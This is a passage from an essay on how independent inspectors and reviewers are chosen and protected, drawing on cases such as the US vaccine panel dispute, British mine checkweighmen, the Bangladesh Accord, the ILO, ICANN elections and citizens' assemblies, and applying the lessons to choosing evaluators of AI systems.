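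The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 appointees. In *Reply Brief for Federal Defendants-Appellants*, its lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), accept that courts can enforce fair balance by reviewing a decision that relies on an unbalanced committee, but say courts cannot review the appointments themselves. This might be enough for vaccines, because a change to the schedule has obvious legal effects that someone can challenge. It would work badly for a panel whose job is to warn about dangerous AI models, because if a minister filled the panel with people who never issued a warning, there might be no decision to take to court.

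At the appeal hearing on 6 October, some judges had doubts about the order. Chief Judge David Barron said it was hard to know what harm the block on the appointees was meant to address, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The appeal was still pending in mid-November, so Murphy's ruling remained the latest decision on the appointments. Even if the government wins, the committee's votes and the January schedule will stay suspended for now.

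### A year without a committee

The committee has not met since December 2025. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* describes the effect on insurance coverage of a new Moderna flu vaccine, which regulators approved in August 2026 for people aged 50 and over. Without a recommendation from the committee, private insurers don't have to cover it, and some patients have paid for it themselves. Older flu vaccines are still free for most people.

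Siri and the medical groups both point out that Kennedy could have ended the gap by appointing a properly chosen committee. The government answers that the groups would challenge any new committee, and their lawyer did say after the ruling that they would act against further appointments. Owermohle and colleagues report that Richard Hughes, who argued the case for the groups, put the threat more narrowly, saying they would challenge any new committee unless it was qualified and chosen through the proper process.

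The government does not seem to have hurried. It waited six weeks to appeal and another six to ask for a faster decision, according to the list of filings in Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v Kennedy et al*. It did not publish a call for new members until 30 October. Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* gives the date of the next meeting as 24 February 2027.

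The courts stopped the new committee from acting after nine months, but by then it had changed national policy. They have not provided a working committee in its place. Meanwhile, doctors' organisations have published their own vaccine advice. When the American Academy of Pediatrics did so in August 2025, Kennedy warned that doctors who did not follow the CDC's list could lose their legal protection if a vaccine injured someone.

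### Whether a government may choose its own experts

Supporters of the dismissals can make a good democratic argument. Voters elected the president who chose Kennedy, but not the committee. Vaccine researchers train one another and review one another's papers, and under the old system past members helped find new ones. If the whole profession made the same mistake, a minister might be one of the few people able to correct it. Some of the committee's questions are also about values. Experts can measure how often a vaccine prevents serious illness, but that doesn't settle how much inconvenience or risk a family should accept to protect other people.

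This is a strong argument for letting the government make the final decision and appoint some critics, but a weaker one for replacing the whole committee. The head of the CDC could already reject the committee's advice, and voters would then have seen that the government had gone against its experts. Once the government replaces the experts, that disagreement is harder to see, so voters have more trouble judging the government's decision.

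Replacing everyone also makes the committee's support less informative. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the changes a government proposes are sound, and that an independent committee supports 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the others. Its support then raises the chance that a change is sound from 50% to 82%. If the minister picks members who will support everything, the chance stays at 50%. This can happen without anyone lying, because the minister can choose people who sincerely agree with him. Members may also become more cautious after seeing 17 others lose their seats.

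The two sides disagree most deeply about why so few vaccine experts share Kennedy's doubts. His supporters suspect that the profession shuts out dissenters, while his critics think the evidence has persuaded most people who studied it. The balance rule does not settle this, but it requires members to have expertise rather than any particular opinion, so Kennedy could still appoint critics of current policy who have spent their careers studying vaccines.

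Government appointment did keep manufacturers from choosing the committee, but it gave the members no protection from the government.

### What could have protected the committee

Staggered terms, which end in different years, would slow a takeover. If the 17 members served four-year terms and about four seats came up each year, a new secretary would have to wait until the third year to appoint a majority. This would give courts and voters time to react, but a government might spend half its time in office with advisers its predecessor chose. Staggering alone would not have stopped Kennedy, because he could end every member's term early.

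Members therefore also need protection from dismissal except for good cause, such as hiding a conflict of interest or never attending meetings. The European Commission can dismiss members of its AI panel only for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality. Under a rule like this, Kennedy would have had to make a case against each of the 17 members. Any with serious undeclared ties to manufacturers would have been removed, the others would have stayed, and the public would have learned whether his accusation was true. However, a government could not remove an adviser for poor judgement or for holding views that voters had just rejected. Somebody other than the minister would also have to decide what counts as good cause, or the minister could treat disagreement as misconduct.

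Letting several bodies nominate members would make it harder to fill the committee with one person's allies. State health departments, medical colleges and patients' groups might each nominate three people for each of their seats, and the secretary would have to choose from those lists. These groups would probably not have nominated so many people without experience of vaccines. But this would not have prevented the dismissals, and a secretary who disliked every nominee could leave the seats empty. To prevent that, the law would need to set a deadline after which the first person on the list got the seat automatically.

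This protection takes the most power away from voters, who can't remove the head of a medical college. The nominating bodies also have interests. Siri calls the American Academy of Pediatrics a trade association that protects its members' profits, and the academy did argue, as part of its case, that the January schedule gave its doctors unpaid work. A fair compromise might let the secretary fill six of the 17 seats freely. An elected government could then appoint critics of its choice, but they would have to persuade at least three other members to win a vote.

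All these protections together would not have stopped the government from changing the schedule in January without consulting the committee. The best defence against that is a duty to consult, which Murphy found in the laws that tie insurance and other benefits to the committee's recommendations. A law on AI could similarly require a government to get and publish its reviewers' opinion before approving a model. The government could still overrule them, but it would have to do so publicly and give its reasons.

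## Inspectors chosen by workers in British coal mines and Bangladeshi factories

A reviewer whom the affected people appoint does not have to please a minister. In 1860 British coal miners won the right to appoint a checkweighman, who stood at the top of the mine and checked the weights on which the miners' pay depended. In 2013 trade unions won an equal say in choosing the chief safety inspector for more than a thousand garment factories in Bangladesh.

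### Why miners wanted their own man at the scales

Many miners were paid by how much coal they dug, but the owner's clerk recorded the amount at the surface while they were underground. The clerk could write down too little, or declare a tub badly filled and refuse to pay for any of it. Unscrupulous owners withheld pay for a considerable share of the tubs this second way.

Many pits paid miners by the tub without weighing the coal. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1905), the official report of Parliament, the MP Compton Rickett recalled that tub sizes varied between collieries and tended to grow as machinery improved. A miner could therefore dig more coal for the same money, though Compton Rickett did not accuse the owners of intending fraud.

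Scottish Shale's *Checkweighman* describes the same job in shale mining. The checkweighman watched the owner's weigher, estimated how much of each load was dirt, and checked the weight of the tub itself. He wrote the result in his own book beside the miner's name and agreed the figure with the weigher. His role was to keep the owner's weigher honest on the miners' behalf, and nobody expected him to be neutral.

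Suppose 200 miners each dig three tons a day and the clerk records 5% less than they dig. The owner gets 30 tons a day without paying for them. A checkweigher who earns a miner's wage would cost each of the 200 men 0.5% of his pay and could save him 5%. In a pit with ten miners, he would cost each of them 10%, which is more than he could save them.

### Who voted, who paid and who could remove him

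The Act of 1860 let the miners at each pit appoint a checkweigher, but only from the men already working there, so the owner could dismiss him like any other employee. Miners at Barnsley chose John Normansell, and his employer promptly sacked him and barred him from the pit-head. A court fined the employer, who appealed, and the union litigated for two years before Normansell got his job back.

The Act of 1872 strengthened the checkweigher's position slightly and based pay on the weight of coal rather than the size of the tub. The *Coal Mines Regulation Act 1887* went much further. It let everyone whose pay depended on the weight of coal take part in choosing the checkweigher, and it no longer required him to work at the mine. Its text is in the Irish Statute Book because Ireland was then part of the United Kingdom.

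Owners had to give the checkweigher every facility he needed, including a chance to test the weighing machine, and committed an offence if they didn't. A government inspector also had to examine the machine at least once every six months to make sure it was accurate. The checkweigher made sure that the owner's employee used it properly.

Under the Act, the checkweigher could record the weights and tell any miner what he had recorded, but he could not interfere with the weighing or interrupt the work. Weighing usually went on without him if he was away. If he and the owner's man disagreed about a deduction for stones or a badly filled tub, the two sides chose a third person to decide. If they couldn't agree on one, a local judge appointed someone.

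Every miner gained from honest weights, so each had a reason to let the others pay the checkweigher. If a majority chose him by ballot, the 1887 Act let him recover a share of his wages from every miner paid by weight, including those who had voted against him or arrived since. The men could also appoint a checkweigher without a ballot, but he then had no right to recover his wages this way.

The checkweigher still had to collect his wages. The mine owner could deduct them from the miners' pay if most of the miners agreed, but the checkweigher then relied for his income on the man he was checking. Otherwise he had to sue. In 1898 an MP complained that employers could recover penalties under the Act in the police court, while checkweighers had to use the slow county court. Hansard records the government's answer that a checkweigher's wages were a debt like any other.

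The rules on removal protected a checkweigher better than American law protected Kennedy's vaccine advisers. To remove a checkweigher, the mine owner had to persuade a court that the checkweigher had obstructed the mine, interfered with the weighing or the workmen, or gone beyond his duties at the mine in a way that harmed the owner. If the owner won, the miners could choose the replacement, so the owner couldn't use the procedure to install a friend.

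But the last ground for removal was broad. A checkweigher who noticed that a tunnel roof was dangerous and urged the men at the pit-head to stop work had done more than record weights. Miners still objected to the procedure decades later. In 1923 an MP asked for changes to the rules that let managers seek the removal of a man chosen by ballot, but the minister for mines saw no reason to make them (Hansard, 1923).

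### How owners resisted

Some owners kept the checkweigher away from the scales or fenced them off so that he couldn't see them clearly. Others disputed his sums. The 1887 Act dealt with most of these tactics by requiring proper facilities, so some owners tried to interfere with his appointment instead.

In 1889 a Scottish judge decided that the owners of Knockterra Pit did not have to recognise a checkweigher because they had received insufficient notice of his appointment. The secretary of the miners' union had sent the notice. According to Hansard, the Home Secretary replied that the Act prescribed no particular form of notice, and thought employers would not be justified in refusing a man on such grounds, but his opinion did not overturn the ruling.

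In 1891 an MP told the Commons that several Lanarkshire mine owners had refused the inspector their miners had chosen, though he was of good character, and had threatened to close their pits if the men insisted on him. According to Hansard, he also said that the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, had found nothing illegal in this. In 1893, also according to Hansard, another MP said that an owner could end all the miners' contracts and offer new ones on condition that they did not appoint the same man.

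Only the miners had the right to nominate and appoint a checkweigher, but these owners had gained a veto by threatening the voters. Parliament removed that veto in 1894, 34 years after miners gained the right to appoint. The amending law, also in the Irish Statute Book, made it an offence for an owner or manager to use threats, bribes, promises or notice of dismissal to influence the choice.

Parliament also had to settle who counted as a miner. Some men dug coal for a contractor rather than the mine's owner, and Compton Rickett said that owners had introduced this system largely to weaken the unions. A 1905 Act let fillers and trammers (who loaded and moved the tubs) and many contractors' men vote, and made them share the cost (Irish Statute Book). Everyone entitled to vote had to receive notice of the meeting and have the same facilities for voting.

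The same Act required owners to give the checkweigher a shelter from the weather. Compton Rickett described one owner who was so annoyed at having to obey the law that he pulled down the existing shelter and left the checkweigher in the rain.

### From weights to safety

Nearly 3,000 checkweighers were working by 1905. They settled many small disputes on the spot, including ones that had nothing to do with weight, and unions often drew their leaders from among them. A pit with a checkweigher had, in effect, a union secretary whose wages all the miners paid, whether or not they belonged to the union. According to Hansard, some owners in 1889 refused to meet checkweighers who came to represent the men, and claimed that the 1887 Act prevented it.

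There are no before-and-after measurements of how much underweighing the checkweighers stopped, like those the rechecks in Gujarat provided for pollution. The evidence is indirect. Miners kept paying for checkweighers, and some owners went to great trouble to keep them out. One of the strongest testimonials came from an MP for a South Wales mining valley, who said three-quarters of employers already did what the 1905 bill would require. Parliament extended the system to other trades through the *Checkweighing in Various Industries Act, 1919* (Irish Statute Book).

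Miners could also appoint, at their own expense, two experienced men to inspect the mine itself for dangers. This is closer to what AI reviewers do. It is harder than reading a scale, because inspectors have to judge how dangerous a cracked roof is, and repairing it costs the owner money. Garment workers in Bangladesh faced the same problem.

### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Cracks had appeared the day before. A bank in the building sent its staff home, but factory managers ordered theirs back to work. Auditors for a European business scheme had visited at least two of the factories, but their audits did not cover whether the building was sound.

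The next month, international and Bangladeshi unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with clothing brands such as H&M and Inditex, the owner of Zara. More than 200 brands eventually joined. Unions and brands had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran the Accord, and the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, provided a neutral chair.

This committee appointed the chief safety inspector, who could not work for a brand, a union or a factory at the same time. It promised not to interfere with his work unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. The first chief inspector was Brad Loewen, a Canadian fire-safety specialist. The brands paid for the inspections. Those that bought more clothes from Bangladesh paid more, up to $500,000 a year each.

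The factory owners, whose buildings the inspectors examined, had no seats on the committee. The brands could still force them to cooperate, because a brand had to stop buying from any supplier that refused to make repairs. Brands also had to make sure their suppliers could afford the work. The Accord published a report on each factory, with a timetable for repairs, so a worker, a journalist or a rival brand could see which fire doors were missing.

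The unions could also enforce the agreement, whereas a checkweigher could only report a false weight. If a brand neglected its duties, they could take it to arbitration and ask a court in the brand's own country to enforce the result. Two unions brought arbitration cases in 2016. Both cases were settled, and in one the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs.

By October 2014 the Accord had inspected 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards, including exits that managers could lock, overloaded floors and faulty wiring. It eventually covered about 1,600 factories with roughly two million workers. By its own figures, factories had repaired about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections by 2018 and more than 90% by 2020.

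The inspections missed dangers outside their scope. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory in the Accord, and killed more than ten people. The Accord's engineers had not been checking boilers but began to afterwards. Equal union seats did not prevent this mistake, but the unions could demand that the committee correct it.

### The Alliance and a misleading comparison

Several large North American retailers, including Walmart, Gap and Target, refused to sign the Accord and in July 2013 set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Company representatives sat on its board with outside experts and an independent chair, while Bangladeshi union leaders could only advise the board. Because the unions were not parties to the members' agreement, they could not take a member to arbitration.

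| Power | Checkweigher, 1887 Act | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the inspector | Miners paid by weight | Unions and brands together | A board that the member companies set up |
| Paying | The miners | The brands | The member companies |
| Removing | A court, if the owner complained | The joint committee, for misconduct or incompetence | The board |
| Making findings known | He could tell any miner what he had recorded | Public reports on each factory | Public repair plans for each factory |
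| Enforcing | Fines for an owner who denied him facilities | Brands dropped factories, and unions could take brands to arbitration | Members dropped factories |

When the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its roughly 700 factories had completed 93% of their repairs. The Accord reported about 85% that year. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that inspectors chosen by companies did better than inspectors chosen jointly with unions.

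The figures support neither that conclusion nor the opposite one. Both groups dropped factories that failed to improve, which raises the average repair rate. Suppose 90 factories each repair 95 of their 100 hazards and ten factories each repair only 20. The overall repair rate is 87.5%, but it rises to 95% if the scheme expels the ten and stops counting them. A scheme can also get a higher percentage by finding fewer hazards.

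The factories also differed. The Accord had more than twice as many, and its members may have bought from suppliers in worse buildings or with less money for repairs. Factories that supplied both groups don't offer a fair test, because each group often accepted the other's inspections. A factory that installed a new fire door might have done so for Walmart, for H&M or for both.

The two groups used nearly the same technical standards, however, and both could cause a factory to lose orders. Both reported that most repairs were complete within about five years. The threat of losing a customer was probably enough to get most fire doors installed, regardless of who had chosen the inspector.

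Some differences do follow directly from the unions' role. Only the Accord's unions could penalize a brand for neglecting its promises. The Accord's members also couldn't end their obligations early just because they had tired of them. When the first agreement ran out in 2018, the unions negotiated another with most of the large brands, whereas the Alliance closed on schedule. These differences show that the unions could hold the brands behind the inspections to their promises, but they don't prove that the Accord's inspectors were better engineers.

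### Factory owners get seats

Bangladeshi factory owners complained that foreign brands and unions had set up the Accord as a private regulator in their country and left the owners to pay for most of the repairs. A factory that had lost its place in the scheme went to court, and judges ordered the Accord to leave Bangladesh. The Accord and the owners' association negotiated a handover, and on 1 June 2020 a new body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, took over the inspections.

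Owners, brands and unions each have six of the council's 18 seats. The unions' share therefore fell from half to a third, while the owners, whose factories are inspected, went from no seats to a third. Labour groups feared that the owners would weaken the inspectors or slow the closure of dangerous factories. For instance, an owner on the board might have to consider a new stairwell rule that would cost his own factory $300,000.

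The factory owners know the buildings and pay for much of the work, and a scheme run mainly by foreigners may not last in a country whose courts can expel it. These are good reasons to consult the owners about costs and deadlines, but not to let them help decide who inspects them. The Accord had heard from owners without giving them a vote on the inspector.

The dispute peaked in 2021, when the brands' binding promises were about to expire and the unions threatened to leave the council. That September a new agreement, the International Accord, renewed those promises and the unions' right to take a brand to arbitration if it keeps buying from a factory that won't make repairs. The council still carries out the inspections, so the unions have less say in running them than before.

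### Conditions for choosing well

The miners and the garment workers had several advantages that other affected people may lack:

- **A known group.** Their names were on a payroll, so it was fairly easy to establish who was at risk, even if the law took until 1905 to count contractors' men.
- **An organisation.** A union could find candidates, hire lawyers and keep going after the first defeat. Without one, Normansell would probably have lost his job for good.
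- **Something to check.** Two people could weigh the same tub, or look for the same fire door, and usually agree.
- **A right of access.** Mining law let the checkweigher reach the scales, and the brands' buying power got the Accord's engineers through the factory gate.

They also needed protection from retaliation. The 1887 Act let miners choose a checkweigher from outside the mine, but in Lanarkshire the vote had little practical effect as long as the owner could close the pit over the result.

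An AI company's staff are easy to identify and know better than outsiders what needs checking. Few of them belong to a union, so they would have to organise before they could choose anyone. They already have access, but the company can end it by dismissing them, as OpenAI did to three safety researchers in October 2026. Many also own shares in the company and would lose money if a bad review delayed a model. They would be well placed to nominate an evaluator for questions such as whether safety teams get the computing power that managers promised them, but they have a weaker claim to choose one on behalf of everybody else.

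The people most like the miners are those whose work an AI system manages, such as couriers whose app calculates their pay for each delivery. The couriers are on a list and may have a union, and an expert they trusted could recalculate the pay for a sample of 500 trips, much as a checkweigher reweighed tubs. It is harder to check whether the app allocates the best routes fairly, because someone first has to decide what would be fair.

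Couriers mostly lack a right of access, though some laws now help. Since 2021, German works councils (employees' elected representatives in a firm) that have to assess the use of AI have had a right to call in an expert at the employer's expense, although they must agree the details with the employer. An EU directive on platform work lets workers' representatives choose an expert to help examine the algorithms that manage workers, and larger platforms must pay for this. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

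Employers often rent the software, so a works council's expert may be entitled to everything the employer has and still learn little, because the model and its test results belong to the developer. British miners who worked for contractors had a similar problem, and Parliament solved it by giving them a say at the mine where the coal was weighed. The equivalent for AI would be to give the expert a right to information from the developer as well as the employer.

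The Accord suggests another way to get it. Nurses' unions and hospitals could agree to buy triage software only from developers that admit an inspector they have chosen together. The hospitals would have the brands' role, and the developer would have the factory owner's. The hospitals would have less leverage than the brands, because a clothing brand could choose among thousands of factories, while a hospital may have only three or four suppliers. If all of them refused, the hospitals would have to give in or do without the software.

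The general public meets few of these conditions. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, anyone could be a victim, so the victims could not be listed in advance as workers are on a payroll. They have no union, and several organisations might each claim to speak for them. An inspector could still check some of the developer's claims, and a law could provide access. But the public could not elect an inspector by ballot, as miners could at the pit-head, so someone else would have to nominate one for them.

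## Who speaks for the affected in the ILO delegate dispute and ICANN's elections

Two international organisations, neither of which reviews AI, have had to decide who could speak for groups too large to gather and vote in one place, as miners did to elect their checkweighman. The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets standards for working conditions, lets governments nominate workers' delegates but requires them to seek the unions' agreement first. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses, let users around the world elect part of its board in 2000 and then abandoned elections.

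### One delegate for all of a country's workers

Each member country sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Under the Treaty of Versailles, which founded the ILO in 1919, governments nominated the employers' and workers' delegates, but had to do so in agreement with the organisations "most representative of employers or workpeople" in their countries, if such organisations existed.

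This was difficult in the Netherlands, where workers belonged to several rival union federations. The United Nations' *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders* (2012) reprints an account of the dispute by the registry of the Permanent Court of International Justice, then the world court. In 1919 the Dutch minister of labour invited the five federations he considered most important to discuss a candidate. The least important of the five declined. The largest, the Netherlands Confederation of Trades Unions, thought it was entitled to propose the delegate itself. The other three agreed on a joint candidate.

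The workers' delegate came from the Confederation for the first two conferences. In 1921 the minister instead nominated the three federations' candidate, despite the Confederation's opposition, and the Confederation protested to the ILO. The conference seated the new delegate but asked for a legal opinion on whether the Dutch government had followed the treaty. The Court answered on 31 July 1922 in its first advisory opinion.

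The Court assumed for the purposes of the case that the Confederation, as the largest federation, was also the most representative, though it noted that size alone did not prove this. But the treaty uses the plural "organisations". The Court found no general test of which organisations are the most representative. Each government has to decide based on the circumstances in its country, and the Dutch government had decided that three federations with a larger combined membership than the Confederation's were together more representative.

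Suppose one federation has 110,000 members and five others have 100,000 each. If the largest could insist on its own candidate, the choice of 110,000 workers would prevail over that of 500,000. A published digest of the Permanent Court of International Justice's opinion *Designation of the Workers' Delegate for the Netherlands* (1922) lists the rejection of interpretations that produce inequitable results as one of the opinion's principles.

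The harder question was whether the government could go ahead without the Confederation's agreement. The Court said that governments must aim for agreement with all the most representative organisations, but called this an ideal extremely difficult to attain. If every federation had to agree, any one of them could block the nomination. Governments must therefore do their best to reach whatever agreement will best represent the country's workers in the circumstances. The Court concluded that the Dutch government had done so.

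Albert Thomas, the ILO's director, concluded that other governments had to consult all of the most representative organisations, not just the biggest, and try to get them to agree. He added that this was a binding obligation governments owed one another, not merely a moral one.

The opinion's weakness is that the minister decides which federations count and, at least at first, when he has tried hard enough to get them to agree. A minister who dislikes a large, combative federation can look for smaller ones that together have more members. The three Dutch federations had already cooperated in 1919, so the minister had not obviously brought them together for this purpose, but he did choose when to start siding with them.

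Counting members also lets the majority choose every delegate when there is only one seat. If the three federations had 55% of organised workers and kept cooperating, they could fill the seat every year, and the other 45% would never have a delegate. Rotating the seat in proportion to membership would be fairer, as the Confederation would then fill it in nine years out of 20.

This count left out workers who did not belong to unions. In the early 1920s the Japanese government gave them a large part in choosing the country's workers' delegate, which sounds more democratic because most Japanese workers were not in a union. Unions objected year after year. Léon Jouhaux, a French union leader, argued in 1923 that replacing the will of organised workers with that of unorganised ones would not help unions to grow. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but unorganised workers also had little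 means of checking what the government did in their name. In 1924 Japan let the unions choose the delegate.

### The Credentials Committee and counterfeit unions

The ILO's present constitution keeps the 1919 rule almost word for word. A union that thinks its government has broken the rule can object to the conference's Credentials Committee, which consists of one government delegate, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate. The committee asks the government to respond and reports to the conference, which can refuse to admit a delegate by a two-thirds vote.

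The conference has very rarely refused a delegate, partly because expelling a country's only workers' delegate leaves its workers unrepresented that year. The committee more often criticises the government and asks it to do better. It can also propose that the government report back on its progress, so that the matter is followed up after the conference ends.

Such disputes can last for years. In Djibouti during the 2010s, union leaders objected repeatedly that the government had nominated people who did not represent the country's real unions. They accused it of supporting rival groups that used the unions' names. The committee asked the government for objective and transparent ways to establish which organisations were representative, and the conference placed the government under monitoring, but the objections continued. The committee in Geneva can recognise that the government's account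 is unconvincing, but it cannot easily count Djibouti's union members itself.

Employers have also controlled bodies that were meant to represent their workers. In the early twentieth century many American companies set up "company unions", in which workers elected representatives but the company wrote the rules, provided the money and could close the union down. Some of these unions did settle grievances, but their members had to bargain with the employer that paid for the union, and a company could cite it as a reason not to deal with an independent one. Since 1935 the National Labor Relations Act has therefore barred employers from dominating a labour organisation or giving it financial support. The ban is broad enough that in 1992 the federal labour board applied it to Electromation, a small manufacturer that had set up committees of employees and managers to discuss matters such as absenteeism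 and pay. Critics said the ruling would discourage useful conversations between managers and staff. It may have, but managers and staff could have those conversations without the company deciding who spoke for the workers.

A developer could produce the same problem by setting up a users' council, paying its expenses and inviting it to nominate an evaluator. If the company picked the council's members from its most enthusiastic customers, their nominee would have no better claim to speak for the public than one the company picked itself, even if the members were sincere and well informed. The hospital's software supplier could do the same with a patients' group it already sponsors.

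### An election open to every internet user

ICANN could not rely on recognised organisations because most internet users did not belong to one. The US government had created it in 1998 as a nonprofit to take over coordinating internet names and addresses. The original plan gave nine board seats to technical and commercial groups and nine to representatives of ordinary users, but nobody had agreed how to choose the users' representatives.

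ICANN's board had leaned towards letting users elect directors themselves, but in November 1999 it favoured having users elect a council that would choose the directors. According to the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections*, this set off a fierce debate, and in March 2000 the board agreed to let users elect five directors directly, one from each region. The Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections, monitored the election.

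Anyone with an email address and a postal address that ICANN could verify was eligible, and joining was free. A voter went through three steps:

1. The voter registered on ICANN's website by 31 July 2000.
2. ICANN posted a letter with a personal code, which the voter entered on the website to activate the membership.
3. The voter ranked the region's candidates online during the first ten days of October.

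Afzali (2000) reported in *ICANN Swamped With At-Large Registrations* that ICANN expected about 10,000 registrations but received 158,000. A late surge, mostly from Asia, overwhelmed its server, and ICANN refused to extend the deadline. An observers' statement in ICANN's archive said that quite possibly thousands of people could not register. Letters with codes then arrived late or not at all, especially in countries with unreliable post, and ICANN had addressed them all in the Latin alphabet.

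About 76,000 people activated their membership and 34,035 voted.

| Region | Active members | Votes cast | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46% |
| Europe | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48% |
| North America | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39% |
| Africa | 321 | 130 | 40% |

Hundreds of millions of people could have registered, but fewer than one in 5,000 of them voted. Turnout among active members was 44%, which is respectable for an obscure organisation. ICANN (2000) said it had achieved its goal of a "large, globally diverse membership", while HPCwire (2000), a technology newsletter, compared the election's campaign disputes and low turnout with the troubles of national politics.

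Each region elected one director, so a vote in Africa had as much weight as about 136 votes in Asia. This is hard to defend if directors represent individual users, who ought to count equally. The committee that designed the election thought a single worldwide ballot would be worse, because candidates from regions with few users would almost never win. The UN's AI panel balances its members by region for a similar reason. The committee also expected worldwide elections for the remaining four seats to restore some balance, but ICANN never held them.

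### Who got onto the ballot, and who won

ICANN's board had a large say in who appeared on the ballot. A committee it appointed nominated some candidates, and others had to collect endorsements from members. A draft rule required support from 10% of members, although candidates had no direct way to contact them. Critics said this would put outsiders at an unfair disadvantage. The committee that designed the election feared the rule would keep outsiders off the ballot altogether, and suggested lowering the threshold to 2%. Each region's ballot could have up to seven candidates.

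Outsiders won seats in North America and Europe, so if ICANN's managers tried to fix the result, they had little success. North America elected Karl Auerbach, an engineer at Cisco whom ClickZ's *The Election Is Over* (2000) described as a fierce critic of ICANN. He received 1,075 votes, against 771 for Barbara Simons and 725 for Lawrence Lessig, and won after the votes for less popular candidates were redistributed. Europe elected Andy Müller-Maguhn, a spokesman for a German hackers' club.

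The more serious worry was that an organised group might capture the election. Media coverage brought in many more voters in Germany than in other European countries. Media campaigns also raised registration in Japan, China, South Korea and Taiwan, and the Carter Center thought governments or companies had sponsored some of these campaigns. A Japanese civil-society group later reported that a Japanese company and some government agencies had apparently solicited registrations and votes for a Japanese candidate.

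Only some of this counts as capture. Germans who read about the election and voted for a German were doing what voters usually do. A government agency that asks its staff to register is closer to capture, because those voters may be serving the agency's interests instead of their own as internet users. Some people in Asia also seem to have registered in batches, so a few of them may have voted on behalf of others. ICANN could not rule this out, because one person with several email addresses could fairly easily register more than once.

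The Carter Center judged the election largely open, competitive and transparent, but said that weaknesses in registration made it virtually impossible to assess the integrity of the voters' list. Its judgement on the rules deserves some caution because the report's author had sat on the committee that designed the election. The Markle Foundation, a charity that wanted the election to happen, also helped pay for the election and the monitoring. The author disclosed all this and described the failures at length, which makes the report more credible, but an observer with no part in the design might have judged it more harshly.

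### Replacing the voters with a committee

ICANN spent the next two years debating what to do. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study (2001), a project by researchers and civil-society groups, described a major debate over how the public could take part in running the internet's key technical functions. In 2002 the board adopted rules that ended direct elections and gave a nominating committee the power to choose eight of the fifteen voting directors. A new advisory committee for internet users would appoint five of the nominating committee's members, and technical bodies, the domain-name industry and other groups would appoint the rest.

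Supporters of the change had good arguments. Running a secure worldwide election would have been expensive, and ICANN could not tell how many of its voters were real. A few thousand voters could decide a seat, so as the stakes rose, a company or government would have had more reason to register its own supporters. Most users had no opinion about how internet addresses were assigned and no reason to form one. A committee could interview candidates, check them for conflicts of interest and look for skills the board lacked, which 17,745 voters could not do together.

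Opponents could reply that most of these faults were fixable. A bigger server would have let more people register, and ICANN could have posted its letters in more languages and checked the list more carefully. The Carter Center recommended similar improvements after the first attempt. Low turnout is also a strange reason to abolish the election, since doing so replaced 34,035 voters with a committee of about 20.

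They could also point to what the elected directors had done. Auerbach asked to see ICANN's corporate records, refused the conditions that managers put on his access, and sued. In July 2002 a California judge ruled in his favour. A nominating committee might have chosen someone just as stubborn, but a group made up largely of people who work with ICANN would be more likely to choose someone they expected to get along with.

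Whether ICANN should have filled its public seats by election or by committee depends largely on what the seats were for. A careful committee would probably do better at finding directors who understood the system and had no financial stake in it. The election, despite its flaws, was better for seating directors whom ICANN's managers could not have picked and could not quietly drop. The same choice arises with reviewers of AI. A developer's critics may accept that a committee has found a competent evaluator and still want proof that the committee would have been willing to appoint someone the developer feared.

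ICANN could have kept some of both by having the committee propose four qualified candidates for each public seat and letting users choose among them, with a route onto the ballot for outsiders. In 2010 ICANN added one voting director, whom representatives of its user groups select. Those groups are made up of organisations and individuals who follow ICANN's work, so the new seat gave interested users a spokesman again but did not restore elections open to everyone.

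### Choosing citizens by lot

Selection by lot does not require members or volunteers. The Gujarat lottery matched auditors with factories, whereas a citizens' assembly uses a lottery to choose its participants. The organisers invite a large random sample of the public. From those who accept, they draw a smaller group that matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. The group hears from experts, discusses the subject over several days and makes recommendations.

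Belgium held a citizens' assembly on AI in early 2024, while it was chairing the EU's council of ministers. Sixty residents, chosen at random and balanced to reflect the country's population, met over three weekends and presented their views on how Europe should handle AI. The panel gave only general advice, but a similar group could interview three evaluators and choose one as the reviewer, much as a jury hears expert witnesses.

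The three methods leave out different people and are open to different kinds of manipulation.

| | Recognised organisations | Open election | Selection by lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Members of organisations that the authorities recognise | People who hear about the vote and register | Randomly invited people who accept |
| Who is easily left out | People without an organisation | People with little time, interest or internet access | People who decline, and small groups by chance |
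| Who can tilt the result | Whoever decides which organisations count | Whoever can mobilise the most voters | Whoever briefs the group and writes the shortlist |
| How people can punish a bad choice | Members can replace their leaders | Voters can choose someone else next time | They usually can't, because the group has dissolved |

A large advantage of choosing a reviewer by lottery is that a developer can't win people over before their names are drawn, as it might by getting to know the leaders of a patients' association or paying for advertisements before an election. The people drawn also have no careers in AI to protect and don't need the developer to invite them back.

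Sixty people are too few to include every kind of patient, though. If one person in 100 has a rare illness that the hospital's AI system handles badly, a random group of 60 has about a 55% chance of including nobody with it. Quotas for age and sex would not help. A group of 300 would reduce that chance to about 5%, but would cost far more to bring together.

Many people the organisers invite also refuse. If only one in 20 accepts, those who do may be unusually interested in AI or have more free time at weekends. Organisers can correct for age and education more easily than for interest in AI. Payment, childcare and a translator would bring in some people who would otherwise stay at home.

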